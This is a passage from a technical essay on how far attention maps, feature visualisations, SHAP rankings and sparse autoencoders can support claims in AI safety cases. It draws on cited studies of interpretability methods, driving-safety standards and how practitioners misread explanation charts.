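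*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examines a case closer to a typical safety claim, in which a language model is told not to use a certain word. In the hardest cases, the average attention weight on the words "Do not" was 0.006 whether the model obeyed or failed. The weight on the forbidden word itself was 0.012 when the model obeyed and 0.011 when it failed. A map that shows attention on a prohibition is therefore poor evidence that the model will follow it. However, these figures are averages over many heads and could hide a difference in a few of them.

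Vision-language models, which answer questions about images, produce attention maps that resemble the weld heat maps. *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found a correlation of 0.001 between a map's sharpness and the answer's correctness across 3,090 examples, although many people take a sharp map, concentrated on the right object, as a sign of a reliable answer. Hiding the 30 per cent of the image with the most attention nevertheless lowered accuracy by 8.2 to 11.3 percentage points, so the models needed those parts. *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* (2026) gives the same two figures for LLaVA and PaliGemma, so it should not count as independent confirmation. As with the hand-sign maps, a fair comparison would also hide an equally large area elsewhere in the image.

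An attention map may highlight the relevant object and still miss what determines the answer. In *Where To Look?*, Kumar S, Bhatt and Singh (2026) used causal tracing, which corrupts a model's input and then restores parts of the model's internal state to see which ones bring the answer back. The parts with the most effect often lay outside the object.

### Wording that a safety case could defend

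An author can safely write, "In layer 3, head 5, the attention weight on 'dull' was 0.6, the highest in the review." Anyone with access to the model can check this claim, but it would rarely help a safety case because hardly any safety goals concern attention weights.

Showing that the model does or does not rely on something requires an intervention, which means deliberately changing the input or the model and measuring the output. In *Process then Retrieve* (2026), for example, removing the 10 heads that contributed most to PaliGemma's processing of images made its captions measurably worse, and removing 50 made them rely heavily on generic language. This is evidence that the captions depend on those heads, but not that they depend on the particular regions highlighted in a map.

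*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines faithfulness in a way that a safety case author could adapt. Under this definition, scores are faithful if they predict the effects of a stated set of interventions within a stated tolerance, and if training has prepared the model for the altered inputs or internal states. An author who adopts the definition has to say in advance what result would count against the claim. Doing so also answers recent calls, reported by Barez and colleagues, for interpretability claims that others can reproduce and prove false.

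For the biography classifier, a suitable intervention is to swap "Ms." with "Mr." and "she" with "he" in every test biography. The result is ordinary text like the text the model saw in training, unlike a weld radiograph with part of the image painted over. As with the mushroom app, the map would mainly help suggest the experiment.

Pruthi and colleagues had 5,037 test biographies. If swapping the listed gender words changed none of the predictions, an assessor could be 95 per cent confident that the swap would change the prediction for fewer than 0.06 per cent of similar biographies, since (1 − 0.0006)⁵⁰³⁷ is about 0.05. The safety case's author could then write, "Swapping the listed gender words changed none of 5,037 predictions." A reviewer who suspects that first names or women's colleges also reveal gender could add them to the list and repeat the test.

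## Synthetic images of what a network unit detects

A feature visualisation is meant to show what a single unit of the network responds to in any input, whereas a heat map or attention map applies to only one input. If feature visualisations did this reliably, an assessor who had one for every unit could search them for units the network ought not to have.

### Climbing the gradient

The method, activation maximisation, relies on the same kind of gradient as the weld maps. It leaves the trained network alone and changes the image:

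1. Choose a unit. In a convolutional network this is usually one filter, also called a channel, and the target is its average response.
2. Start with random noise.
3. Calculate the gradient of the unit's activation for every pixel.
4. Change every pixel a little in the direction that raises the activation.
5. Go back to step 3 and repeat, often a few thousand times.

*Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) writes steps 3 and 4 as

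$$x \leftarrow x + \eta\, \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x}$$

where *x* is the image, *f*(*x*) is the unit's activation and *η* sets the size of each change. The process ends near a local maximum, an image that no small change can improve, so different noise at the start may lead to a different picture.

Without further restrictions, the result is mostly fine speckle, which Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, call "a kind of neural network optical illusion". Researchers therefore add constraints. *SALVE* (2025) combines the activation with two penalties, which gives an objective of the form

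$$\text{maximise } f(x) - \lambda_1 \lVert x \rVert^2 - \lambda_2\, \mathrm{TV}(x)$$

The first penalty discourages extreme pixel values. The second, total variation (TV), adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels and so discourages speckle. The researcher chooses *λ*₁ and *λ*₂.

In an invented example with no penalty on pixel values, a speckled image gives a unit an activation of 10 and has a total variation of 8, while a smooth image of fur gives it an activation of 7 and has a total variation of 2. If *λ*₂ is 0.1, the speckled image scores higher, by 9.2 to 6.8, but if *λ*₂ is 1, the fur image scores higher, by 5 to 2, even though the unit is the same.

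Other constraints affect the picture differently. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert describe most of the ones below, and *Back to the Baseline* (2025) describes the one that holds frequencies fixed.

| Constraint | What the researcher does | Effect on the picture |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothness | Penalises differences between neighbouring pixels, or blurs the image at each step | Removes speckle, but also discourages genuine edges |
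| Robustness | Shifts, rotates and rescales the image at random before each step | Keeps patterns that survive small movements |
| Fixed frequencies | Gives coarse and fine detail the same strength as in the average image of a dataset | Makes the picture more realistic |
| Learned prior | Searches only among images that a generative model can produce | Looks most like a photograph, but may contain things that come from the generative model |

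Some newer methods steer an image generator with written prompts. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) argues that converting images to prompts inevitably loses information, and that hand-designed constraints may introduce biases from outside the network.

*Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) introduced several constraints because earlier versions of the technique had produced less recognisable images. *Feature Visualization*, an essay from the research project Explainable Intelligent Systems, points out that this amounts to two optimisations: the program adjusts the pixels to raise the activation, and the researchers adjust the program until they can understand the pictures. A readable picture is therefore weak evidence that the unit itself is easy to understand. The speckle might also matter, because according to the essay nobody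 has conclusively shown that such fine patterns play no part in how networks classify real photographs.

### From dog head to fur

Much of this research uses GoogLeNet, an older image classifier also known as InceptionV1. When Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert visualised unit 143 in one of its middle layers, the picture contained two eyes and some downward curves. They note that a reader might conclude the unit responds to the top of a dog's head.

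They then used the program to generate several pictures at once, adding a diversity term that rewards pictures for differing from each other. Some of the new pictures had no eyes, and one had upward curves. The team revised the description to "mostly about the fur texture". Photographs that activate the unit broadly supported this, including one of a spoon with a colour and texture close to dog fur.

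The team warns that the diversity term, which pushes the pictures to differ from one another, can cause unrelated things such as eyes to appear. An eye in such a picture may therefore mean that the unit responds to eyes, or only that the diversity term favoured one.

A caption can also omit some of the things a unit responds to. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert wrote that unit 55 in a later layer responds to cats, foxes and cars. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) later described the same unit as responding to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Both descriptions may be reasonable, but anyone searching the second for foxes would miss this unit. Researchers call units that respond to several unrelated things polysemantic. A caption can also be too broad. *A guided tour of the first five layers of InceptionV1* describes unit 372, which correlates best with cats but appears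 to detect whiskers that point left.

A synthetic image shows only what activates a unit most strongly, so the largest omission is the unit's weaker responses. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) studied a unit whose synthetic images are always curves. The unit is active in 11 per cent of cases across the dataset, usually only weakly. They write that there is "no substitute" for seeing how a unit responds to real images. Photographs can also mislead, since many of those that activate this unit most strongly are of clocks.

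Calling a unit a "detector" suggests that it responds to one kind of thing and that the network uses it to find that thing. No picture shows either of these. The description "maximising this unit's activation under these constraints produced fur and eyes" reports the result without implying them.

### Predicting a unit's response

If a feature visualisation explains a unit, people who have seen it should be able to predict how the unit responds to a new photograph. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested this in two experiments, with 10 and 23 participants. Participants studied either synthetic images for a GoogLeNet unit or dataset photographs that strongly activate it, and then chose which of two other photographs activated the unit strongly.

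*How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) used a task closer to the question of the dog's head and the fur. The researchers took a photograph that strongly activates a unit and made two copies, each with a square patch over a different place. Participants had to choose the copy that still activated the unit more. Someone who knows that a unit responds to fur should expect a patch over the fur to reduce the activation more than one over the eyes. The participants were 323 crowdworkers and two of the paper's authors.

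| Task | Synthetic references | Photographs as references | No references |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose between two photographs | 82% | 92% | Close to 50% |
| The same, with one reference image | 65% | 73% | Not tested |
| Choose between two patched copies | 67% | 66–67% | 60% |

Guessing would give 50 per cent in every row. The synthetic images carried some information, but ordinary photographs carried at least as much. In the task with two photographs, participants also answered about 3.7 seconds faster and were more confident when they had photographs as references. People with experience of such networks did no better than lay participants, and units the researchers had picked for their clear pictures were not significantly easier than random ones.

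The patch test result is more worrying for a safety case, because a claim about what a unit detects is a claim about what causes it to activate. A simple rule of always choosing the copy that left the main object visible would have scored 63 per cent without any reference images. The synthetic images improved on that by about four percentage points. The test is also limited because a square patch often covers several features at once.

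In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) repeated the task with two photographs for 767 units in nine networks, collecting more than 130,000 responses from over 1,900 people. The networks had between 6.8 and 89 million parameters, and their training sets ranged from about 1 million to 400 million images. None, however large, was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, and photographs worked better than synthetic images wherever the team compared them. The team made no synthetic images for vision transformers, then a newer architecture, because there was no generally accepted method for doing so.

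The task had so far used the photographs that activated a unit most and least in the whole dataset. For two of the networks, the researchers also tried slightly less extreme photographs, from the 99th percentile, which still activate a unit more strongly than 99 per cent of the others. Accuracy with synthetic images fell close to chance. On this evidence, a caption based on a synthetic image describes at best the top 1 per cent of a unit's responses.

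### Separating the picture from the behaviour

In *Don't trust your eyes*, first released in 2023, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) showed that the synthetic image for a unit can be unrelated to how the unit responds to photographs. They added components to a trained network that distinguished synthetic images from natural ones and made a unit respond differently to each. The two kinds were easy to tell apart because a visualisation starts as noise and never comes to resemble a photograph. One unit still responded to feathers in photographs, but its visualisation showed a doughnut. With a small change, the method could make units' visualisations show the Mona Lisa. The network's accuracy on a standard set of photographs fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent.

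A different method made all 512 units in one layer of another network produce nearly identical pictures without changing the network's accuracy. An outside reviewer who had only the pictures would not notice the tampering, as with the doctored attention maps. Geirhos and colleagues concede that such tampering may rarely be a realistic threat, but conclude that a regulator who did not train a model cannot rely on feature visualisations to audit it.

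They also tested an ordinary GoogLeNet. Each unit in its last layer stands for a known class, such as cats, so a good synthetic image for the cat unit should activate much the same earlier units as photographs of cats do. They measured this similarity layer by layer, on a scale where 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. The synthetic images scored close to 0 in roughly the first two thirds of the layers and higher in the last third.

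Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualisations do not explain how networks process natural images. That is a broad conclusion to draw from one visualisation method and the last layer of one network. Synthetic cats also lack the sofas and lawns common in photographs of cats, which could account for part of the difference in how the network processes the two. But the middle layers supposedly respond to parts of objects, such as paws, and a picture that explained the cat unit should activate those layers' responses to cat parts.

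The paper's theoretical result concerns what anyone could infer from a perfect visualisation. Take two invented units that respond to the amount of fur and the amount of eyes in an image, each measured from 0 to 1:

$$f_A = 0.9 \times \text{fur} + 0.1 \times \text{eyes}, \qquad f_B = 0.1 \times \text{fur} + 0.9 \times \text{eyes}$$

Units A and B both respond most strongly, at 1, to an image full of fur and eyes, and least, at 0, to an image with neither, so their visualisations are identical. For a furry spoon, with fur at 1 and eyes at 0, unit A responds at 0.9 and unit B at 0.1. The visualisations don't show whether a unit responds strongly or weakly to the spoon.

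Geirhos and colleagues prove a general version of this. Suppose a reader knows which images produce a unit's highest and lowest activations, *f*_max and *f*_min, and what those activations are. Without looking at the images, she can always guess the midpoint for a new input, and her error will never exceed

$$\frac{f_{\max} - f_{\min}}{2}$$

For neural networks in general, whatever rule she uses to predict the activation from the two images, her error on some other network with the same two images will be at least that large. She cannot even be sure whether the activation will be nearer the top or the bottom of the range. She could predict it exactly if the unit's response were constant or a straight-line function of a single input, but no image classifier is that simple.

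This result concerns what the pictures can guarantee, and it does not show that the misleading alternative is common among trained networks. Borowski's participants could not have scored 82 per cent if the pictures were uninformative. The result also assumes that the reader sees only the two extremes of the range. Photographs from the middle would help her tell unit A from unit B.

### Suggestions and proof

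Defenders of feature visualisation can reply that the pictures were meant to suggest hypotheses, not prove them. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert treated "dog head" as a guess and checked it against photographs. They also wrote that the method will never give a fully satisfactory understanding by itself. Google's *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018), which announced a follow-up, acknowledged that the earlier work had not shown how units connect to what the network does in practice. Geirhos and colleagues also recommend the pictures for exploration but not for confirmation.

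Defenders of feature visualisation have sometimes made stronger claims for it. *Zoom In*, by Olah and colleagues, says that a feature visualisation establishes a causal link, because everything in the picture is there to make the unit more active. It adds that a feature visualisation and photographs from the dataset together already make "quite a strong argument" that one GoogLeNet unit detects dog heads from any angle. But a smoothness penalty or a learned prior changes the picture for reasons unrelated to the unit, and the diversity term can add eyes to it.

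Their case for curve detectors is much better. The synthetic image is only one of seven arguments, so an author who cites it alone leaves out most of the evidence. The researchers also drew artificial curves, rotated photographs until the unit stopped responding, and built a replacement circuit with hand-set weights that behaved much like the original.

Newer papers add some checks. *Probing the Probes* (2025) made synthetic images for directions in a network's activations that stand for concepts such as boats and horses, and found them consistent with typical photographs for the same directions. Both kinds of image come from the top of the activation range, so the comparison cannot show what happens at lower activations.

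A stronger check applies the method where the answer is already known. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) did this with a model that predicts activity in regions of the human brain. For the fusiform face area, a region known to respond to faces, the pictures consistently looked like faces across runs. But the clearest face did not come from the run with the highest activation, and the paper recommends choosing representative pictures by eye. This is sensible for illustrating a known result, but in a safety case it would let an author who expects a face pick the run that looks most like one. Including the pictures from every run would avoid this.

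Photographs are only a partial substitute for synthetic images. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) found that features in early layers often respond to only a few small patches of a photograph, sometimes just one, so the whole photograph does not show what activated them. The paper displays the patches instead.

### Claims that no unit detects something

A catalogue of such pictures is most tempting to use as evidence that a network does not detect something. Suppose a developer sells a network that checks whether passport photographs are sharp and well lit. To show that the network treats people fairly, the developer makes and captions a picture for every unit. None of the captions mentions headscarves, so the developer writes, "No unit in this network detects headscarves."

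A claim that a certain unit detects fur depends on one caption. The developer's claim depends on all of them, and on each being complete. It could be false even though every caption is a fair description of its picture:

- A unit might respond to headscarves at 70 per cent of its maximum and to something else at 100 per cent.
- A polysemantic unit might have "headscarf" as a meaning that did not appear in its picture.
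- The person writing captions might have put "folded cloth" or "dark oval around a face".
- The network might represent headscarves by a combination of units, none of which has a picture that looks like one.

Researchers now generally assume the last possibility, which is one reason they label features in language models instead of single units.

 

Cammarata and colleagues show how much work it takes to argue that even one unit detects nothing else. To try to establish that their curve detector has no meaningful secondary function, Nick Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand, without seeing how strongly each one activated the unit, into curves, imperfect curves, curves facing the wrong way and images with no curve. By the team's measure, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55 per cent of the unit's total output. The team attributes the rest to labelling errors and noisy images,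 partly because a further analysis revealed faint curves in many images that he had labelled as having none. But that analysis used feature visualisation, so the check was not fully independent of the method. The team concludes only that any secondary function would have to be rare.

GoogLeNet has roughly 7,000 units, so repeating this for every unit would mean labelling about 5.6 million images. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel estimate that running their test on the whole network would cost around $25,000. That is affordable, but the test measures how well people can predict a unit's responses, not whether a particular response is missing.

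How strongly an empty search indicates that the network has no headscarf unit depends on how often people would overlook one. Suppose they would overlook it half the time and would never report one that wasn't there. The likelihood ratio is then 1/0.5 = 2, which raises an assessor's confidence that there is no such unit from 50 to 67 per cent. For the assessor to reach 95 per cent, people would have to overlook such units no more than about 5 per cent of the time. Nobody has measured this rate for the passport network, and the near-chance results at the 99th percentile suggest that it would be high for any unit that responds to headscarves less than maximally.

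An assessor can look for the missing concept directly by training a simple classifier on the activations in each layer to distinguish matched photographs of people with and without headscarves. If the classifier succeeds on new photographs, the network carries the information, even if the developer's claim about single units is true. She would still have to edit headscarves into and out of the photographs to find out whether the information affects which ones the network rejects.

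## Feature rankings and the causal chains that driving standards require

For most of the pictures so far, an author could describe one output in too many different ways. Engineers who assess self-driving cars can face the opposite problem, where no fair description of the output supports the claim they need. *Output Type Before Quality* (Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues, 2026), a workshop paper by four NVIDIA employees, calls this the evidence-type gap. It compares what safety standards for driving require with what explanation methods produce.

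### A chain and a list

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers AI in road vehicles. As Priyadershi and colleagues report, it describes a chain of cause and effect. A triggering condition activates a fault or weakness in an AI component, the component makes an error, and the error can spread through the system until the vehicle behaves dangerously. Other clauses require the developer's safety analysis to identify these faults, weaknesses and errors. An invented chain might run:

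low sun → washed-out camera image → network misses a red light → car does not brake → car enters the junction

Each arrow is a claim that could be false. For example, the network might have missed the light because a lorry was in the way, in which case the first two steps did not contribute to the accident.

Priyadershi and colleagues cite a survey of 84 papers on explainable AI for driving in which the most frequent method was SHAP, short for Shapley additive explanations. SHAP gives each input feature a score for its contribution to one prediction, and software usually displays the scores as a bar chart with the largest at the top. The method borrows a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing a team's winnings among its members. For one prediction, it works as follows:

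1. Start from the model's average prediction.
2. Reveal the features one at a time, and record how much each one changes the expected prediction.
3. Do this for every possible order of the features, and average the changes for each feature.

The scores, written Φ, add up to the difference between the prediction and the average:

$$f(x_0) = \Phi_1(x_0) + \dots + \Phi_d(x_0) + E(f(X))$$

Suppose two models predict how many metres a car will stray from its path, using only glare and speed. When a feature is unknown, we average the model's prediction over that feature's typical values.

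| What the model knows | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither feature | 2 | 2 |
| Glare only | 5 | 8 |
| Speed only | 3 | 6 |
| Both | 12 | 12 |

In model A, glare adds 3 metres if it comes first and 9 if it comes second, so its score is the average, 6. Speed adds 1 metre if it comes first and 7 if it comes second, so its score is 4. In model B, the order makes no difference and the scores are also 6 and 4, so the two bar charts are identical. But replacing the glare with typical conditions at the same speed would reduce model A's prediction by 9 metres on average and model B's by 6.

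The scores also leave out how the features affect each other. If "missed red light" were a third feature, it would have its own bar, but the chart would not show whether the glare or a lorry had caused the miss. More accurate scores would not help, because the output would still be a list. An engineer can write "glare caused the network to miss the light" beneath the chart, but she would be adding that causal claim herself.

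A ranking can even suggest a causal link that does not exist. *cc-Shapley* (2026) describes a case in which a feature does not affect the outcome, but both affect a third variable. For example, a model might use cabin vibration and road roughness to estimate whether a car has left its lane. Leaving the lane and driving on a rough road both cause vibration. When the road is rough, the roughness could explain the vibration, so the model lowers its estimate of the chance that the car has left its lane. Road roughness therefore gets a negative score, and a reader might wrongly conclude that rough roads help cars stay in lane.

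Sheh and Monteath (2018), in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, distinguish explanations of which attributes a system used from explanations of how it used them. They put heat maps and importance statistics in the first group, and decision trees and chains of logical rules in the second. For accident investigation and legal compliance, they think people need the system's true reasons, not just a plausible account of its behaviour. The causal chain in ISO/PAS 8800 is even more demanding, because it runs from the sun, outside the system, to the movement of a car.

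### Nineteen criteria and six methods

To find where such mismatches occur, Priyadershi and colleagues derived 19 criteria from ISO/PAS 8800 and three other publications: ISO 26262, on failures of vehicle electronics; ISO 21448, on hazards that arise when nothing has broken; and AMLAS, University of York guidance on assuring machine learning in autonomous systems. The criteria cover seven stages of a system's life: hazard identification (four criteria), safety requirements (two), data management (three), model development (one), verification (two), monitoring in use (three) and incident investigation (four).

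They then scored six methods by the form of their output, regardless of how well anyone had applied them. For example, the first criterion for hazard identification is that the "output contains a directed causal path from input condition to hazardous behaviour". A structural causal model satisfies it because it is a graph of variables joined by arrows, with an equation for each variable. SHAP fails it, and a counterfactual explanation, which describes a changed input that would have led to a different answer, satisfies it partially because it covers one path at a time.

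| Method | Satisfies | Partial | Fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural causal model | 16 | 3 | 0 |
| Causal tracing | 9 | 7 | 3 |
| Counterfactual explanation | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| SHAP | 4 | 6 | 9 |
| Written reasons from the driving model | 3 | 9 | 7 |
| Grad-CAM | 2 | 3 | 14 |

Grad-CAM, one of the two heat-map methods in the weld study, performs worst. The written reasons are short statements that some driving models produce as they decide, each giving an action, its target and the reason for the action.

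To compare methods at one stage, Priyadershi and colleagues give two points for "satisfies", one for "partial" and none for "fails". The gap is the best causal method's score minus the best non-causal method's score, divided by the maximum. The four criteria for hazard identification are a directed chain, the size of each effect, control for other factors that could explain the effect, and a list of triggering conditions. The structural causal model gets all 8 points, and the best non-causal method, the counterfactual explanation, gets 3:

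$$\frac{8 - 3}{8} = 62.5\%$$

The gap between the best causal and the best non-causal method is 50 per cent for both incident investigation and data management. Priyadershi and colleagues call causal methods necessary wherever the gap is at least 30 per cent, which excludes the other four stages. In those four stages, the best non-causal method does at least as well as the best causal one. SHAP is admissible for safety requirements and verification, and Grad-CAM for verification only, so a developer who cites a SHAP chart as a verification result is not making the mistake the paper describes.

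### What "causal" means in a standard

These scores depend on how one reads the standards. Where a clause requires causal evidence, Priyadershi and colleagues interpret "causal" as the computer scientist Judea Pearl does. Pearl distinguishes questions about association, such as how far cars stray on days with glare, from questions about intervention, such as how far they would stray if someone added glare and changed nothing else. Data about association cannot answer questions about intervention without further assumptions.

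Engineers also use "causal" for any well-reasoned account of how a failure came about, and Priyadershi and colleagues concede that other readings would favour causal methods less. ISO/PAS 8800 gives their reading some support because it lists causal Bayesian networks and counterfactual analysis among its techniques, though listing a technique does not make it a requirement. Two of the four criteria for hazard identification, those on the size of effects and on other possible explanations, formalise what the clauses imply rather than what they state.

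The team did the scoring itself and plans to bring in outside raters. It checked that lowering any single score by one step changes none of the three verdicts, but a looser reading of "causal" would change many scores at once. If that reading raised the best non-causal score for hazard identification from 3 to 6, the gap would be 25 per cent and the verdict would change.

The rubric also assumes that the explanation method must supply the whole causal chain. Safety engineers have long worked out the causal links in fault trees from their knowledge of a design and tests of its parts. A team could build the chain for the red light in the same way, using SHAP only to decide which conditions to test first. SHAP's ranking would still contain no causal links, but that would not mean the developer needs a causal explanation method.

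The paper is slightly too strict in calling SHAP purely associational. In *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) note that the common version is "interventional": it replaces some of the model's inputs and recalculates the output. This tests how the model responds to changed inputs, but not cause and effect on the road. Günther and colleagues say that people commonly misinterpret such scores as revealing causal relationships in the world.

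### Seven ways to spoil a video

Priyadershi and colleagues tried three of the six methods on one NVIDIA driving model. They took 1,996 clips of real driving and made altered versions of each, using brightness, darkness, random noise, fog, motion blur, rain or a blocked sensor at several severities. Including the unaltered clips, this gave 79,840 cases. They measured how far each alteration moved the model's path, and repeated the analysis with ten random divisions of the clips into training and test sets.

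Each method produced the kind of output the rubric predicted. The team calls this a sanity check rather than a validation, since it knew in advance that SHAP produces lists and causal models produce graphs. The content of the outputs is more informative and counts against the favoured method. In all ten divisions, the causal graph contained a route from brightness, darkness and noise to path deviation, but fog, motion blur, rain and the blocked sensor never appeared in it.

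Yet all four affect the driving model, since a simple comparison of clean and altered clips showed an effect for each of the seven alterations. The program that built the graph kept an arrow only if a statistical test detected a dependence at a significance level of 0.01. At the more usual 0.05, fog also appeared, but the other three were still missing at 0.10. Priyadershi and colleagues attribute the omissions to smaller effects and to columns of data that were at least 92 per cent zeros, on which this test performs badly.

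An engineer who cited the graph could easily have written, "Rain does not affect the planned path." The claim would be false, though the evidence for it would be in the right format. As with the passport network and headscarves, the absence of an effect from a visualisation supports the claim that there is none only if the method would probably have shown a real effect.

The simple comparison measures a causal effect, in Pearl's sense, although Priyadershi and colleagues call it correlational. They added simulated rain to the clips and changed nothing else, so the difference between the clean and altered versions is an effect of that rain. The comparison shows how much the simulated rain changes the planned path, but it doesn't identify the steps in between. A safety case could defend the claim "Adding simulated rain to 1,996 clips moved the planned path by an average of *x* metres" without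 SHAP or a causal graph.

In one clip, the car approached a stop signal slowly, and extra brightness moved its path by more than 32 metres. SHAP ranked brightness eighth, below features such as the shape of the path. The causal model's analysis identified a symptom further down the chain. It could identify brightness only because the data recorded which alteration the team had applied. The driving model's written reasons did not change, but the team had chosen the clip partly because they stayed the same. Across many cases, inferring the alteration from its effects was right 30.4 per cent of the time, slightly less often than always guessing the most common alteration would have been (30.8 per cent).

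SHAP did somewhat better at narrowing the search. In comparable failures, where the path moved but the written reasons stayed the same, it ranked the true alteration among its top five features 52.9 per cent of the time. The scores came from a model that explained only about 12 per cent of the variation in path deviation on test data, so a stronger model might have ranked the causes better. Priyadershi and colleagues accept that a method can be useful for screening even if its output is in the wrong format. They also stress that the right format does not guarantee correctness, since a causal graph with false arrows would still meet their criterion for a directed chain.

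### How data scientists read the charts

A ranking could still support a modest claim about a model if its readers understood the scores. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) studied whether data scientists understand them. They interviewed six data scientists about problems they commonly face, then planted such problems in census data. They watched 11 other data scientists examine a model that used this data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Five used SHAP, and six used a generalised additive model (GAM), which adds up a separate curve for each feature and is simple enough to plot directly.

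In one of the six planted problems, 10 per cent of the high earners had their age replaced with 38, the average, so predictions jumped at that age. Only four of the 11 participants noticed anything odd. One participant with the GAM charts said of the jump, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it", and decided that it made sense. On average, participants found 2.5 of the six problems but rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

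Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with experience of machine learning, about half of them for each tool. All had access to a tutorial. Asked what the score axis meant, few could explain it:

| Type of chart | Accurate | Partly accurate | Repeated the axis title | Did not understand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One prediction | 5.6% | 16.4% | 23.4% | 54.6% |
| One feature across many people | 1.9% | 7.5% | 43% | 47.6% |
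| Overall ranking | 1.9% | 1.9% | 48.2% | 48% |

Many users thought the scores were the model's predictions or the correct answers. The percentages combine users of both tools, SHAP and the GAM. SHAP users answered four multiple-choice questions about the charts less accurately than GAM users did.

The researchers rearranged the feature names for about half the participants, so that the least important features appeared as the most important. These participants had less confidence in the model, as they should have. But they found the explanations about as reasonable as the other group did, and were about as willing to deploy the model. This result suggests that if a safety case reports that experts found a chart reasonable, that report has a likelihood ratio close to 1 for the claim that the chart is right.

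People may even do worse with charts than without them. In *Interpretability Gone Bad*, Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024) gave 119 practitioners a similar task. Those with ready-made SHAP or GAM charts spent about a fifth as long on it as a control group without them, and their answers were 17 per cent less accurate. The control group took longer partly because it had to find or write its own code. The researchers think that people with charts stopped once they had an answer that seemed good enough. Interactive tools, which the researchers had expected to encourage more careful thought, did not solve the problem.

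Experience is not a reliable remedy either. Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, watched 12 experts and 11 novices use SHAP on a model that predicted who survived the *Titanic*. The novices answered 80.9 per cent of ten questions correctly and the experts 74.2 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance in groups this small. Novices studied the charts closely and made up stories to explain them, such as older passengers failing to reach the lifeboats, while experts skimmed the charts and trusted them less. One expert could not tell whether a SHAP value of −0.86 was a slope (it is not).

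The same habit appears in published research. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) examined business papers that used SHAP or LIME, a related method. In 75.4 per cent of them, researchers interpreted the scores as the direction of an influence, and in 97.8 per cent as its strength. One example is the advice to choose features with positive average SHAP values because they have "positive effects" on the outcome.

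### Putting the limits on the chart

Günther and colleagues propose that the provider of a chart should be responsible for stating what readers may conclude from it. In their example, a doctor uses a model that predicts heart disease. A 43-year-old patient's score for age is −0.22, and a 53-year-old's is zero. The doctor may infer that the first patient's predicted risk would be higher if he were older. But in one of the models in the paper, the prediction falls as age increases, even as the scores on the chart rise. Changing the age also changes the scores of other features, such as chest pain during exercise, which the chart for age does not show.

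The doctor's inference is safe only if the model is additive, meaning that it adds up separate contributions from each feature, as model B does in the glare example. Few complex models are, but one may come close for a group of similar patients. Günther and colleagues measure how much each feature's score varies among patients who share the same value of that feature. If this variance averages no more than *ε* for each of *d* features, some additive model matches the real one within the group to a mean squared error of at most

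$$d^2 \varepsilon$$

With 10 features and an *ε* of 0.0001, the bound is 0.01, which corresponds to a typical error of up to 0.1. For a predicted probability of disease, that could mean 40 per cent instead of 30, so even small variances may leave a doctor with a loose guarantee.

Their proposed explanation card adds a more direct check to the chart. The provider takes the 50 patients most similar to the current one, changes each one's age while keeping everything else the same, and plots the largest and smallest changes in the prediction as two dotted lines. If the lines are close together, the card includes a description of how the prediction changes with age, and if they are far apart, it includes a warning that the chart does not show this. The useful part of the card therefore comes from intervening on the model, much like the simulated rain.

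A similar card for the stop-signal clip would have to mention that the model behind the ranking accounted for about 12 per cent of the variation in path deviation. An investigator who knew that would have had good reason not to rule out brightness just because it ranked eighth.

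## Feature labels and circuit diagrams from language models

Age, glare and brightness already had names when researchers calculated SHAP scores for them. In a language model, researchers must first find the quantities worth naming and then name them, so the pictures they publish already include wording they chose. "Feature" here again means a direction in the model's activations, not an input variable as in the driving studies.

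### Splitting an activation into features

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes an activation for each token at every layer. Since single units are often polysemantic, researchers look for features spread across many units. They assume that a model represents far more concepts than it has units, and that each activation is the sum of a few feature directions out of a very large stock. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to recover this sum:

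1. The encoder turns the activation *x* into a list of feature strengths *z*, most of them zero.
2. The decoder multiplies each strength by that feature's direction *d*ⱼ and adds up the results, which gives a copy of the activation, x̂.
3. Training adjusts both parts to make the copy accurate while keeping the strengths few and small.

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = b_{dec} + \sum_j z_j d_j$$

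$$\text{minimise } \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j |z_j|$$

The network learns *W*, *b* and the directions in training, ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and *λ* sets the penalty on active features.

This penalty partly decides what the features are. For example, an invented activation of two numbers, (2.2, 1.6), can be built from three directions: "bridge" (1, 0), "San Francisco" (0, 1) and "tourism" (0.6, 0.8). Bridge at strength 1 plus tourism at strength 2 reproduces the activation exactly, and so does bridge at 2.2 plus San Francisco at 1.6. The penalty favours the first version because its strengths add up to 3 instead of 3.8, but this does not prove that the model itself divides the activation this way.

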